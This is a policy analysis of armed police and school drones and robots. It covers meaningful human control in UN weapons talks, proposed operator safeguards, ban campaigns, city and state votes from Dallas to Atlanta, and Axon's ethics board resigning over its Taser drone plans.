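Police and school machines almost certainly fall outside these talks. The convention covers armed conflict, and since governments amended it in 2001 it has expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. The experts' wording also moved away from policing as they finished their work. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, human control was needed to ensure compliance with international law in general and the law of war in particular. Three days before the experts adopted their report, Bonnie Docherty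 of Human Rights Watch welcomed similar wording in another paragraph of the latest draft because it left room for human rights law (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). When the group's chairman presented the adopted text the following week, he described human control as a requirement for complying with international law "applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

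The December 2025 draft definition of a lethal autonomous weapon could include a system even if someone used it only to injure. The adopted definition is less clear about less-lethal machines. It covers a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), which seems to exclude Tasers and pepper gel. But according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, the chairman said on the record that a system's capability is what matters, whatever its designers intended. Since a Taser can kill, someone could argue that an autonomous Taser drone meets the definition, at least on a battlefield.

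The chairman's explanation is also relevant to standing instructions. If soldiers pick out a specific group, such as a particular formation, their decision counts as a human choice of target. If they name only a category and the system determines which members to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. "Anyone holding a gun" is a category, so a police chief who claimed to have chosen the target by writing that description would be making an argument that the experts did not accept even for war.

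The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted the experts to go further and ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. One reason was that such weapons would spread from armies to police forces. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC argued that police use would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch also expects autonomous weapons to reach law enforcement. The UN General Assembly affirmed in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that human rights law applies to these weapons, but such a resolution does not specify how long a police operator needs to look at a screen.

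### Conditions an inspector could check

No treaty defines human control for a school or a police department, so whoever permits the machine would have to define it. The five conditions below cover most of what Heyns and the theories require. An operator who knows the scene and has time to decide can respond to the relevant reasons, as tracking requires. A named person makes tracing possible. Heyns's demand for a judgement about each person becomes a rule of one decision per use.

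| Condition | What an inspector would look for | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the scene | The operator can see the person's hands and the people nearby, and knows which officers are in the building | The screen shows a cropped figure labelled "gun" |
| Time to decide | In realistic drills, operators notice when they should hold off | The weapon fires after a two-second countdown |
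| Power to refuse | Silence, a refusal or a lost signal all result in no force | An operator has to justify refusing but not firing |
| One decision per use | Each burst of gel, shock or collision needs a new command, as does each new person | One approval releases several drones |
| A named person responsible | The record shows who decided, what that person could see and why | The record names only "the team" |

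No fixed number of seconds is the right measure of enough time to decide, because a man firing down a hallway takes less thought than a boy standing still with something in his hand. Drills would be a better measure if they included people the operator should not spray, such as a deputy in plain clothes, a student with a phone or an attacker who has surrendered. If operators sprayed the deputy in one drill out of five, they would need more time or better information, whatever the official time allowed. Experiments are needed to find out how well people use the power to refuse under pressure.

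The armed school drones appear to meet the condition on refusal, since a drone uses no force if its pilot does nothing. Responsibility is less clear because the company divides the work among a team, so a pilot may spray someone whom a colleague has identified as the attacker. The record can name one responsible person only if the same person saw the target and made the decision. A district could require this in its contract.

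Requiring a separate decision for each use of force matters most as force escalates. The company's next step after pepper gel is a collision, but someone with gel in his eyes may stumble forward because he can't see. The pilot has to look again and judge whether the person is still attacking, and a single approval for the whole sequence would remove that check. These conditions also depend on the seller keeping to them, and Axon's ethics board came to doubt that Axon would.

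### The Policing Project's rules for police robots

The most detailed attempt to put such ideas into policy comes from the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school where Isaacs and Friedman worked on police robots. The centre's *Police Robots* offers lawmakers a template with sections on accountability, force and surveillance, and covers both ground robots and drones.

The Policing Project's *Accountability* section says that human operators should decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with people, and that the system should automatically record their commands. The robot may still avoid obstacles by itself. If software helps decide where to send it, a human must take part in the decision. Anyone who speaks to a member of the public through a robot must be human and must begin by giving their name and agency, so a person facing a police drone would know who was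 giving the orders.

Several of the rules would let outsiders check what the police and sellers say. State attorneys general or inspectors general would carry out routine audits. An independent body would test whether robots were safe around people, and sellers would have to supply data to support their marketing claims. If a police department bought Campus Guardian Angel's drones, the company would need such data to support its claim about the lives they would have saved in past shootings. Sellers would also need a way to disable a robot that a department was using unlawfully, and lawmakers could let injured people sue.

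The Policing Project is stricter about force than the position this section began with. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, reports that under the project's framework robots should use neither lethal nor non-lethal force, and should touch people only in special circumstances, such as protecting them during a rescue. Isaacs told the magazine that his team supports a moratorium and does not rule out armed robots for ever, but that "at least now, the evidence isn't there". His team's rules on operators and records would therefore apply to unarmed robots, and a human decision would not be enough to justify arming one.

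A rule against force still leaves some useful work for a robot at an armed standoff. Isaacs and colleagues report that in 2016 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used one to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. The rule could allow such an operation if the robot took the gun without hurting the man.

Someone who accepts the Policing Project's reasoning but hopes the moratorium can be lifted one day would need to know what evidence would justify lifting it. Drills that include people the operator should not spray would provide some of that evidence, but they would not show whether police who had the drones would use force more often.

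### Whether the term is too vague to bind anyone

Many governments can endorse human control because each can decide what it means. At a meeting to prepare for the November conference, Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and called for negotiations on a treaty. Russia's delegate also called human control important, but said that each state should decide what form it takes and that he saw no need for new restrictions. Turkey was willing to join the consensus in September, but stated for the record that the wording about control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. Companies that sell drones can also decide what human control means when they advertise them.

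Meaningful human control is a vague standard, but law relies on vague standards all the time. Courts decide what counts as "reasonable" force or care one case at a time, and people learn from the decisions. The Policing Project takes this approach when it asks for "a reasonable degree of control" over robots. It accepts that courts have probably not yet defined the phrase and refers them to research on how people work with robots. A vague standard can also settle easy cases immediately. For example, no sensible reading of meaningful human control allows a machine to spray anyone it finds holding a gun while the control room staff watch.

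That answer depends on someone other than the weapon's user interpreting the standard. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so any government that dislikes a stricter reading can block it. A city or school district, however, can write the five conditions into a contract, have an inspector run the drills, and refuse to pay if the operators fail them. It would still have to decide how many mistakes in those drills are too many, because the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't set a limit.

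## The case for a ban, and how cities and states have voted

Under a ban, a city would not have to decide how many mistakes in a drill are too many. Since 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has called for a ban on police putting any weapon, from bullets to tear gas, on a robot or drone. Its ban would apply whether a person or software controls the machine, and regardless of how well a pilot performs in drills.

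Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit fully autonomous weapons everywhere, including in policing and border control, because letting machines attack people without meaningful human control "crosses a moral line". That argument doesn't cover piloted machines, but Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* also urged officials around the world to consider copying a New York City bill against all armed police robots, including piloted ones. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has campaigned through its state branches. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts supported a bill in that state, calling weaponized robots "an unacceptable threat to our safety and basic rights".

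A pilot who decides on each use of force already meets much of the demand for human control, so opponents of piloted machines need another reason to ban them. Their main reason is a prediction about what police would do with armed machines once they owned them.

### From emergencies to everyday use

EFF uses the term "mission creep" for when police acquire a tool for extreme situations and end up using it in ordinary ones. One of its examples is the cell-site simulator, which imitates a phone mast so that police can locate phones. Developers built it for foreign battlefields, American police adopted it in the name of fighting terrorism, and they later used it to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food. But an officer may be far more willing to locate a petty thief with a tracking device than to shock one with a weapon.

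EFF's example from New York is closer to an armed drone because it involves a protest and a device that could hurt people. The city's police paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to settle a lawsuit over their use of a Long Range Acoustic Device, a powerful loudspeaker, to punish protesters. A settlement doesn't prove what happened. EFF expects armed robots to keep people from going to protests at all.

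Unarmed police drones give some idea of how fast use can grow. San Francisco's police flew theirs about 350 times in 2024 and more than 3,500 times in the first five months of 2026, a rise from roughly 29 flights a month to 700. Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that this growth has outpaced the department's written policy and escaped city and state oversight. Elsewhere in California, police are asking to fly drones on everyday patrols as well as in emergencies, according to CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026).

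If a police department that launches camera drones 700 times a month armed them with Tasers, its pilots would not fire on every flight, but they would be able to. A rule reserving the weapon for emergencies would leave the police to decide which flights counted as emergencies.

EFF also says that taking a technology away from police is much harder than preventing them from buying it. It therefore wants legislators to act before anyone has armed a police drone, although this means asking them to ban something whose effects nobody has measured.

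### Distance and bystanders

Axon and Campus Guardian Angel say that a pilot who is in no danger can wait before using force. EFF expects armed robots to increase excessive force because their operators are far away. It argues that an officer at the scene will generally see more of what is going on, including chances to calm someone down, than an officer watching a laptop miles away, and that the remote officer may feel less empathy for the person on the screen.

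Both effects could be real, since distance may weaken an officer's reluctance to use force as well as his fear. Neither EFF nor the companies have measured which effect is larger.

The companies' demonstrations leave out the danger that an attacker shooting at a small, fast drone will hit people running away behind it. In June 2026, EFF wrote that the demonstrations do not make clear whether the school drones can see what is behind them. It also expected pilots using force in a chaotic scene to accidentally hurt bystanders and people trying to help.

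Supporters of using drones against school shooters count it as a gain if a gunman fires at drones instead of children, which is plausible once a lockdown has emptied the corridor. But if a drone arrives within seconds, many students may still be running for a door, so it could draw fire when the most people are behind it.

Finally, EFF worries about hacking. Intruders have already taken over police surveillance cameras, and EFF expects them to try the same with armed robots. This concern applies equally to piloted and autonomous machines, unlike the objection about empathy.

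### What a ban would have to cover

After governments failed to agree on binding rules for autonomous weapons in November 2026, EFF turned to legislators at home. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, wrote on November 30 that many lawmakers and residents were realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. That is a fair description of most places that have debated the matter, though Maine does have such a law for drones.

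EFF argued in its June article that a ban should cover both drones and ground robots, because a rule about one leaves police free to arm the other. It said the ban should forbid all bodily harm, including harm from Tasers, pepper spray, rubber bullets and collisions. Under its proposal, cities and states should not buy weaponized machines or use multipurpose machines to hurt people. The rule on multipurpose machines matters because police can turn an ordinary robot into a weapon in an afternoon, as they did in Dallas.

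Legislators leave out the demand to include less-lethal weapons more often than any other. A ban on deadly force would not stop a police department from buying a drone with a Taser, and no company is trying to sell American police or schools a drone with a gun. In schools, such a ban would still allow the pepper gel and might not prevent ramming, since the company presents a collision as a way to stop an attacker without killing him.

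### Dallas, New York and the California law

In 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers, shot seven other people and hid in a parking garage. Police strapped a bomb to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot and killed him with it. This was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022). Only a rule about how police use robots could have made a difference, because nobody had bought an armed robot and a ban on buying them would not have applied.

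On March 18, 2021, New York City council members Ben Kallos and Vanessa Gibson introduced a fifteen-line bill restricting police use of robots. The month before, police had taken an unarmed 70-pound Boston Dynamics robot to an operation in the Bronx, and people had protested on social media. The bill, quoted in Wood's *A New York City Councilmember has proposed the first bill*, prohibited police from using, or threatening to use, "a robot armed with any weapon", and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause death or serious physical injury.

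The words "any weapon" covered Tasers and pepper spray. The second prohibition would have covered a case like the one in Dallas even if someone argued that a robot carrying a bomb was not "armed". Human Rights Watch called the bill a model for other places, but the council never enacted it.

California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2021, requires police to get approval from their city council or other governing body before they fund, acquire or use equipment on the law's list of "military" equipment, which includes drones and robots. It does not ban any weapon. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors noted in its ordinance that the requirement also covers certain equipment police acquired before 2022. Police must put a draft policy online 30 days before a public hearing, according to the City of San Diego's *Assembly Bill (AB) 481*, and council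 members must vote on the policy again every year.

The law exposed a gap in the San Francisco police department's rules. The department had acquired its robots between 2010 and 2017 but, by its own account, first addressed using force with them in its 2022 policy. For at least five years, it had owned machines like the one in Dallas without a rule on whether officers could use them as the Dallas police had.

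AB 481 works less well where nobody pays attention. Voice of OC, a news site in Orange County, reports that most cities approve their lists with little discussion and without reviewing the equipment. LAist's *Did Santa Ana greenlight a drone program?* reported that Santa Ana police failed to comply with the law for two years and admitted "we messed up".

### Oakland and San Francisco, 2022

Oakland's police were the first to test the law with an armed robot, proposing in October 2022 to fit robots with shotguns. Within a week, a public outcry led them to drop the plan. They chose pepper spray instead, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). EFF's broader ban is meant to prevent this outcome, where protest against a lethal robot leads police to choose a less-lethal one.

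San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 3 on November 29, 2022, to approve the police department's equipment policy. The policy allowed police to use robots in training, arrests, critical incidents, urgent situations and searches under a warrant, and to check suspicious devices. Police could use robots for deadly force only when the risk of someone dying was "imminent and outweighs any other force option available to SFPD".

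EFF objected that the first part was so broad that police could bring an armed robot to every arrest and house search. The second part was much narrower, but it did not cover force meant only to injure, so the department's general rules on force would have applied.

The San Francisco police said they had no plans to put guns on robots. According to their department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building where a violent or armed person was hiding, and the charge would "incapacitate or disorient" that person. The department classified the charge as an intermediate use of force, one level below the category for serious injury or death, but accepted that it could kill. A ban on deadly force would therefore need to define deadly force, because police could otherwise classify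 an explosion as a lesser level of force.

The board also added a safeguard that only senior commanders could authorise a robot to use potentially deadly force. The department named three such posts, while a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2022) mentioned two. Supervisors Dean Preston, Hillary Ronen and Shamann Walton still voted against the policy, and Preston said police had made "zero showing of necessity".

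Opposition grew over the following week. About 44 local organisations, including the ACLU of Northern California, signed a letter from EFF to the board, and the city's public defender sent another. Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, said he had become uncomfortable with it. He wrote that he did not think "making state violence more remote, distanced, & less human" was a step forward.

On December 6 the board reversed itself in two votes, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Aaron Peskin moved to separate the robot section from the rest of the policy and send it back to the Rules Committee, and the board agreed by 8 votes to 3, with Rafael Mandelman, Catherine Stefani and Matt Dorsey against. The supervisors then unanimously approved the remaining policy, which temporarily banned police from using robots for deadly force. News reports gave different counts because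 EFF reported the first vote and the Associated Press the second.

Five supervisors had changed sides: Mar, Peskin, Connie Chan, Myrna Melgar and Ahsha Safai. Mandelman and Dorsey objected that nothing had changed since the first vote. They were right that the case for the robots was the same, since no new evidence about the robots' safety or usefulness had appeared in a week. Preston answered that the public had not had enough time to comment. The reversal is therefore good evidence that many residents disliked the idea, but it does little to show whether the policy would have saved lives or caused deaths.

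The amended policy became an ordinance after one more vote. The Rules Committee does not appear to have sent a new robot section back to the board since then. In June 2026 EFF still cited the 2022 ban as San Francisco's policy and criticised it for covering only deadly force, so the supervisors' temporary measure has apparently lasted for years.

### The votes of 2026

Three cities voted in 2026 on police drones that carried no weapons. Their close results are weak evidence of how those cities would vote on armed drones.

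Santa Ana's council approved the purchase of drones from Axon on February 3, in a reported 4–3 vote. The count comes from an AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Santa Ana council approves police drone program in close 4–3 vote* (2026), but New Santa Ana (2026) also named three opponents in its report on the $683,000 programme. The council had also split 4–3 in August 2025, over the police department's whole equipment policy, which included beanbag rounds and armoured vehicles. CALÓ News named the four members who supported that policy, and none of them opposed the drones. The same majority seems to have prevailed both times, so the second vote may reflect a settled disagreement about policing more than a judgement about drones.

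The city council in Portland, Maine, reversed its position in the opposite direction from San Francisco's. It rejected a $45,316 drone 4 to 3 in November 2025 and approved the same purchase on March 2, 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). Police wanted the drone for searches, crash scenes and high-risk incidents. Residents worried that federal agents might obtain the footage through Axon's cloud storage.

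A 6–6 tie vote in Minneapolis on July 16 defeated a free 75-day trial of Skydio drones. sUAS News' *‘Eyes in the sky’* (2026) reported that the drones would have flown from a fire station to emergency calls and sent back live video. Opponents objected to weak privacy safeguards and to Skydio's work for federal immigration enforcement. Three days before the vote, Wired reported that Skydio had left hours of San Francisco police drone footage exposed on the internet.

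Critics in the Minneapolis debate did raise mission creep. A student activist told Canizares, in *Minneapolis Drone Contract Fails in 6-6 Council Vote*, that many council members had said a trial, once begun, "would never end". LaTrisha Vetaw, the council member who proposed the trial, replied that it was worth trying if it saved one life. Defenders of armed robots make the same argument. Its weakness in both cases is that it counts the lives a machine might save but leaves out the harm it might do.

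Two other cities considered weapons directly. On April 30, Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced Int. 871, a new version of New York's failed bill, and it is in the council's public safety committee. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), it would bar police from using or threatening to use armed robots, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause physical injury. The 2021 bill had said "death or serious physical injury". Without "serious", the rule would also apply to a robot that knocked someone over and broke their wrist, with no need to argue about how bad the injury was.

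Atlanta council member Liliana Bakhtiari introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology (H.A.L.T.) Act after the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a military command for autonomous warfare in September. She feared that the technology would soon reach city police. The council backed the act on October 19 (Ritchie, 2026, *Atlanta City Council halts 'robots with guns,' endorses Starbucks boycott*).

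The scope of Atlanta's ban is less clear. Abusaid (2026), in *'Robots with guns'*, described the bill, as Bakhtiari introduced it, as a ban on police acquiring AI tools that can use lethal force without human oversight. Such a ban would not cover a piloted Taser drone, both because its maker does not intend it to kill and because a human fires it. Yet Bakhtiari said the legislation would ban Taser drones, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026), which described the bill more broadly as covering "weaponized AI systems". If Atlanta's police want such a drone, the city's lawyers will have to decide whether a machine with a human pilot counts as an AI system.

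### What the state laws and bills forbid

States differ on which weapons to ban and on who may not use them. The table includes the city measures for comparison.

| Measure | Status | Weapons or force covered | Whom it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine's drone statute | Law | All weapons on drones | Police |
| North Dakota's 2015 statute | Law | Lethal weapons on drones | Police |
| Massachusetts robot bill | Proposal | Weapons on robots | Everyone except defence contractors and police bomb squads |
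| New York's Responsible Robotics Act | Proposal | Weapons on robots and drones | Civilians |
| San Francisco's equipment policy | In force since 2022 | Deadly force by robots | City police |
| New York City's Int. 871 | In committee | Any weapon on a robot, and uses likely to injure | City police |
| Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act | Council backed it in October 2026 | Autonomous lethal weapons; Taser drones too, according to its sponsor | City police |

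Of the two state laws, Maine's is closer to EFF's position, although it covers aircraft and would not stop police from arming a robot on the ground. The weapons ban evidently hasn't made drones useless to police, since at least 22 agencies in Maine already fly them under the statute, according to DroneXL, and Portland's police wanted to do the same.

North Dakota's law has the gap that EFF warns about. It prohibits only lethal weapons on drones, so police there may equip them with Tasers or pepper spray.

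The Massachusetts bill applies to police as well as the public, and would require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property, except in an emergency. Its exception for bomb squads is understandable because they sometimes use explosives to destroy suspicious packages. But the robot that killed the Dallas gunman was a bomb-disposal robot, so legislators would need to limit the exception to bomb disposal to prevent a similar killing. Gizmodo listed the exception among the bill's limitations.

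New York's Responsible Robotics Act would ban people from selling robots or drones with mounted weapons, or fitting weapons to them, according to *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. It is aimed at civilians, so police could still arm theirs. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that opposes police surveillance, called the bill an "important step" but wanted more done about police using robots for surveillance, Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reported. A bill in Montana would have applied to everyone, including local police.

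For school drones, the difference between police and civilians may matter more than the difference between lethal and less-lethal weapons. The pilots in Austin work for a private company. A law like Maine's, which bans every weapon but restricts only police, might not stop a school from hiring them. New York's bill, which places no limits on police, might stop the company if a court decided that a pepper-gel nozzle was a mounted weapon. EFF's rule against buying armed machines would work better if it covered school districts and state grants, because Florida and Georgia are paying for most of the trials.

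### The option that a ban removes

Police reply that a ban takes away a tool that could save a life. San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, called robots with potentially deadly force "a last resort option" and said his department needed the option because mass violence was becoming more common. After the board reversed itself, Symon (2022) reported a complaint that supervisors "don't care if officers lives are at risk".

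Dallas is the strongest example for that reply. The gunman had already killed five officers and might have killed any officer who went into the garage after him. EFF does not deny this, but it wants the ban to apply even where an armed robot might seem reasonable, because it thinks each exception makes the next one easier. Anyone who accepts that reasoning also has to accept that an officer may die because police could not send an armed robot.

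The record since Dallas gives only limited support to that fear of creeping exceptions. More than six years later, the Associated Press reported that police departments had rarely used robots to confront or kill suspects. Protests in Oakland and San Francisco were part of the reason, but killing by robot had not become routine in cities without protests either. If police would use lethal robots only once in many years, a ban would have little effect, good or bad.

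Less-lethal weapons strengthen the arguments both for and against a ban on armed drones. Police use Tasers and pepper spray far more often than bombs, so it is easier to imagine them using a drone with a Taser on a man who won't leave a shop. They would also have more occasions to use one instead of a gun, for example on a man with a knife who has locked himself in a flat. A ban would prevent both uses, so its overall effect on injuries would depend on how often police would have used the drone instead of shooting someone and how often instead of talking to them.

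San Francisco's first policy tried to reserve the option for rare cases by requiring a senior commander's approval. That could work in a long standoff like the one in Dallas, where police had time to plan, but not in a school shooting, where the drone would reach the attacker before a police chief could hear the facts and decide. The only limits that can apply in time are the pilot's judgement and the rules the company has trained the pilot to follow.

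## Whether companies and police would keep to safeguards: the Axon ethics board

Axon asked the outsiders on its AI Ethics Board to help write safeguards for an armed drone, then announced a different armed drone without properly consulting them. The board's twelve members included law professors, an engineer, community organisers and former police officers. Nine of them resigned over the announcement and later published their account with the Policing Project, which the board's chairman, Barry Friedman, directs. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes the safeguards the board wrote and the arguments for and against the drone. The former board members who co-wrote it had all resigned, and one worked for EFF, but it also gives the reasons of the members who wanted to go ahead.

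The board had previously persuaded Axon to keep facial recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw software that collected data from social media. Its members knew they could only advise, and that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

### Project ION

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot. Several members thought that some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests or patrolling the border, were not worth considering. With Axon's agreement, the board considered only the use it found most persuasive, where an officer cannot safely get close enough to an armed person to use an ordinary Taser and might shoot instead. Friedman said in The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* that former police officers on the board had described shootings in their own departments that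 such a device might have prevented.

The board then designed a trial with every safeguard it thought necessary before voting on whether the trial should happen. Members voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt the whole design, so they were judging the best version of the product they could think of.

### What the safeguards were for

Axon had offered some principles of its own, similar to the conditions Smith later attached to the school drone. The board's list was much longer and more specific.

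It ruled out weapons designed to kill and any firing without a human decision. It also barred operators from giving the drone standing instructions, and the board's example was an order to fire on all suspects holding a firearm. This rule protects people like the plain-clothes deputy who runs in with a gun in his hand to help.

The board also wanted a firing lock-out, a device that blocks the weapon until a second person confirms that its use is permitted. If a department allowed the drone's Taser only against armed suspects, the weapon would not fire until a supervisor had confirmed that the suspect was armed. A lock-out guards better against an angry or hasty operator than against an honest mistake, because a supervisor watching the same blurry video may also think a phone is a pistol.

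Officers had to be on the scene to operate the drone, and had to be able to see the drone and the suspect directly before firing. The board wanted them to know what was happening outside the camera's view. It also worried that officers who could work from a distance would get used to doing so, even when someone should be there in person to negotiate with a hostage-taker or watch how a suspect behaves. The on-scene rule had no exceptions, but the direct-sight rule didn't apply when following it would endanger the officer. Operators could have claimed that exception often, since ION was meant to keep officers away from danger.

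All but one member agreed that a city's elected legislators should have to approve the drones before police could use them. The police would also need a written policy that banned every use it did not expressly allow, which would make it harder for them to start using the drones in new situations on their own. The dissenting member thought the policy would be enough. New Orleans police have since published a policy document that allows weaponized drones (Gault, 2026, *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*). By the majority's standard, such a document is not enough unless legislators have also approved the drones.

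If software helped aim the Taser, an independent auditor would have to check the software for racial and other bias and publish the results. The drone would also have to be highly accurate in different kinds of weather and protected against misfires and hacking. The board did not set a minimum accuracy figure, so Axon could have argued that almost any result was good enough.

After each use, the department would investigate and publish a report. A public website would show the suspected offence, the outcome and an edited video, so that people outside the police could judge whether the force was justified. Axon was not to sell the drone where the law prohibited such a website.

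Finally, Axon was to vet its customers and be able to disable the device if a department misused it. One idea was to sell ION as a service that Axon could cut off. This would help enforce the safeguards after the sale, but it relies on Axon to punish its own customers.

### The vote

The Policing Project's *Report on Axon's Project ION* dates the board's 8-to-4 vote against the trial to May 2022. Friedman told The Record that the meeting was "easily our most fraught ever".

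The four supporters pointed out that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in a year. They thought that a remote Taser could greatly reduce that number and that the safeguards limited the risks enough to justify a trial in a few cities. Some of them particularly valued the requirement that legislators approve it.

The eight opponents agreed that ION might save lives and that Axon was willing to build in safeguards, but they doubted that the police would keep to them. A policy works only if someone enforces it, and they thought too often nobody did. Officers had used ordinary Tasers on young children and on people in handcuffs. Legal immunity protects officers from many lawsuits, and when officers lose, their employers almost always pay.

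The Record gives an example from Cincinnati, where in 2017 an officer fired a Taser at a 14-year-old who ran away when police stopped him about a stolen car. The boy, who had nothing to do with the car, fell and broke his collarbone. His family settled a lawsuit without the police admitting wrongdoing. A rule requiring officers to be present would not have protected him, because the officer who fired was at the scene. A lock-out might have protected him if the supervisor had asked whether he was armed.

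The opponents also considered what would happen after a successful trial. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, ranging in size from a handful of officers to thousands, and the board had designed its trial for an ideal agency. Even a careful seller could not vet the people who would use the weapon. A Florida study cited by Friedman and colleagues found that in an average year just under 1,100 officers working for the state's police agencies had previously been fired. Some opponents added that spending on new weapons would leave less money for alternatives to the police, such as help for people in a mental health crisis.

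Members disagreed about how ION would affect other companies. Axon was large enough that a careful product might set a standard for everyone. But the product might also open a market to rivals with fewer safeguards, and competition from them might push Axon to weaken its own.

The opponents' argument is stronger against general sale than against the trial. A trial in a few well-run cities could have shown whether supervisors ever refused to release the lock-out, which nobody could learn from debate. Much of the argument also applies to handheld Tasers, which about 94% of agencies already issue. But a successful trial would have given Axon a product to sell, and the board had no power to decide who bought it, so anyone who voted for the trial had to trust the company to limit sales afterwards.

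### The announcement and the resignations

Less than three weeks later, Axon gave the board a reason to doubt that. On June 2, 2022, before the board had explained its vote to the company, Smith announced the Taser drone for schools. Board members had heard about it only shortly before. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required.

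The board had briefly discussed using the drone in schools but had never evaluated that use or written safeguards for it. The new plan also conflicted with the safeguards the board had written for the police. A remote operator would fly the drone, whereas the board wanted an officer on the scene. The plan relied on networks of cameras in schools, although the board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Members feared that schools would use the cameras to punish pupils for minor misbehaviour. When members asked how a drone would get through closed doors, Axon suggested cutting holes in the doors.

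Nine members resigned on June 6. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight members had voted against the police trial, so at least one of its supporters also resigned. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser from Chicago, could accept an armed drone with the board's safeguards and had voted for the trial, but she rejected the school plan, which she told The Record felt "fanciful" and like an emotional response.

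Axon announced a pause the same day. *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022) quotes Smith as saying that he had meant to "initiate a conversation on this as a potential solution". He had gone public partly because he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, and he denied exploiting the shooting. He also called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman replied that Axon could not have a product ready for a couple of years anyway, and asked, "Why was it necessary to jump ahead like this?"

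Smith may well have been sincere about Uvalde, but his explanation does not answer Friedman's question. He could have started the same public conversation a month later, after hearing why the board had voted against a much more limited drone.

The episode is good evidence that Axon would break a promise to consult its advisers. It is weaker evidence about whether Axon would keep the technical safeguards, because the company never sold an ION drone, so it never had the chance to remove a lock-out that a customer disliked. Axon announced an armed drone despite the 8–4 vote, but paused the project when nine people publicly resigned.

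### What Axon and Skydio have promised since

In September 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. An Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup looked at Axon's website in 2023 and found neither public reports from the council nor its operating principles. The old board's reports seemed to have disappeared from the site.

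Axon kept working towards armed drones. At its conference in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone makers, though the company told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and still a long way off. That April, Axon wrote that it saw opportunities in "less-lethal robotic payloads". In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon had not shipped a drone with a Taser, but Sky-Hero had already developed a device that could disorient people with noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. The device worked with some of Sky-Hero's machines, including a drone, and Sky-Hero advertised it as a "true non-lethal flashbang".

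Some shareholders objected, including the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence. It proposed that Axon stop developing Taser drones and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon replied that the drones could save lives and that no organisation was "better suited to develop it the right way". It also pledged never to build lethal drones. This pledge matches one of the board's safeguards but still allows drones armed with Tasers.

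Axon has said less about arming drones recently. In Axon's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives talked at length about detecting hostile drones and more briefly about sending police drones to emergencies, but did not mention putting weapons on drones. Smith said that customers trust Axon because it builds AI carefully, "with the hard conversations happening up front, not after the fact". In 2022, however, Axon announced its school drone before discussing it with the board. Smith also promised "whole new categories" of product within a year without naming them, so Axon's silence about weapons does not show that the company has decided against them.

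Axon also still faces pressure to be first. In its 2025 annual report, it told shareholders that it makes "bold bets before it is safe to do so" because this gives it an advantage over later entrants. The passage is about training software and AI, and "safe" probably means commercially safe, but a company with that strategy has a reason to announce products before its advisers have finished reviewing them.

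Axon's biggest move into drones is its November 2026 deal with Skydio. Axon became the exclusive reseller of Skydio's drones to public safety agencies in 2021 (Government Fleet, *Axon, Skydio to Bring US-Manufactured Drones to Public Safety*, 2021). The two companies considered a full takeover but decided against it (Page, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*, 2026). Axon will instead take a minority stake without voting rights, and Skydio will stay independent. SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) describes the deal as a way to expand the use of camera-equipped drones that respond to emergency calls.

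The deal therefore gives Axon control over sales of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, but no vote on whether Skydio arms them. Axon could use that control to vet customers, as the board wanted, or to offer them a weapon to go with the drone.

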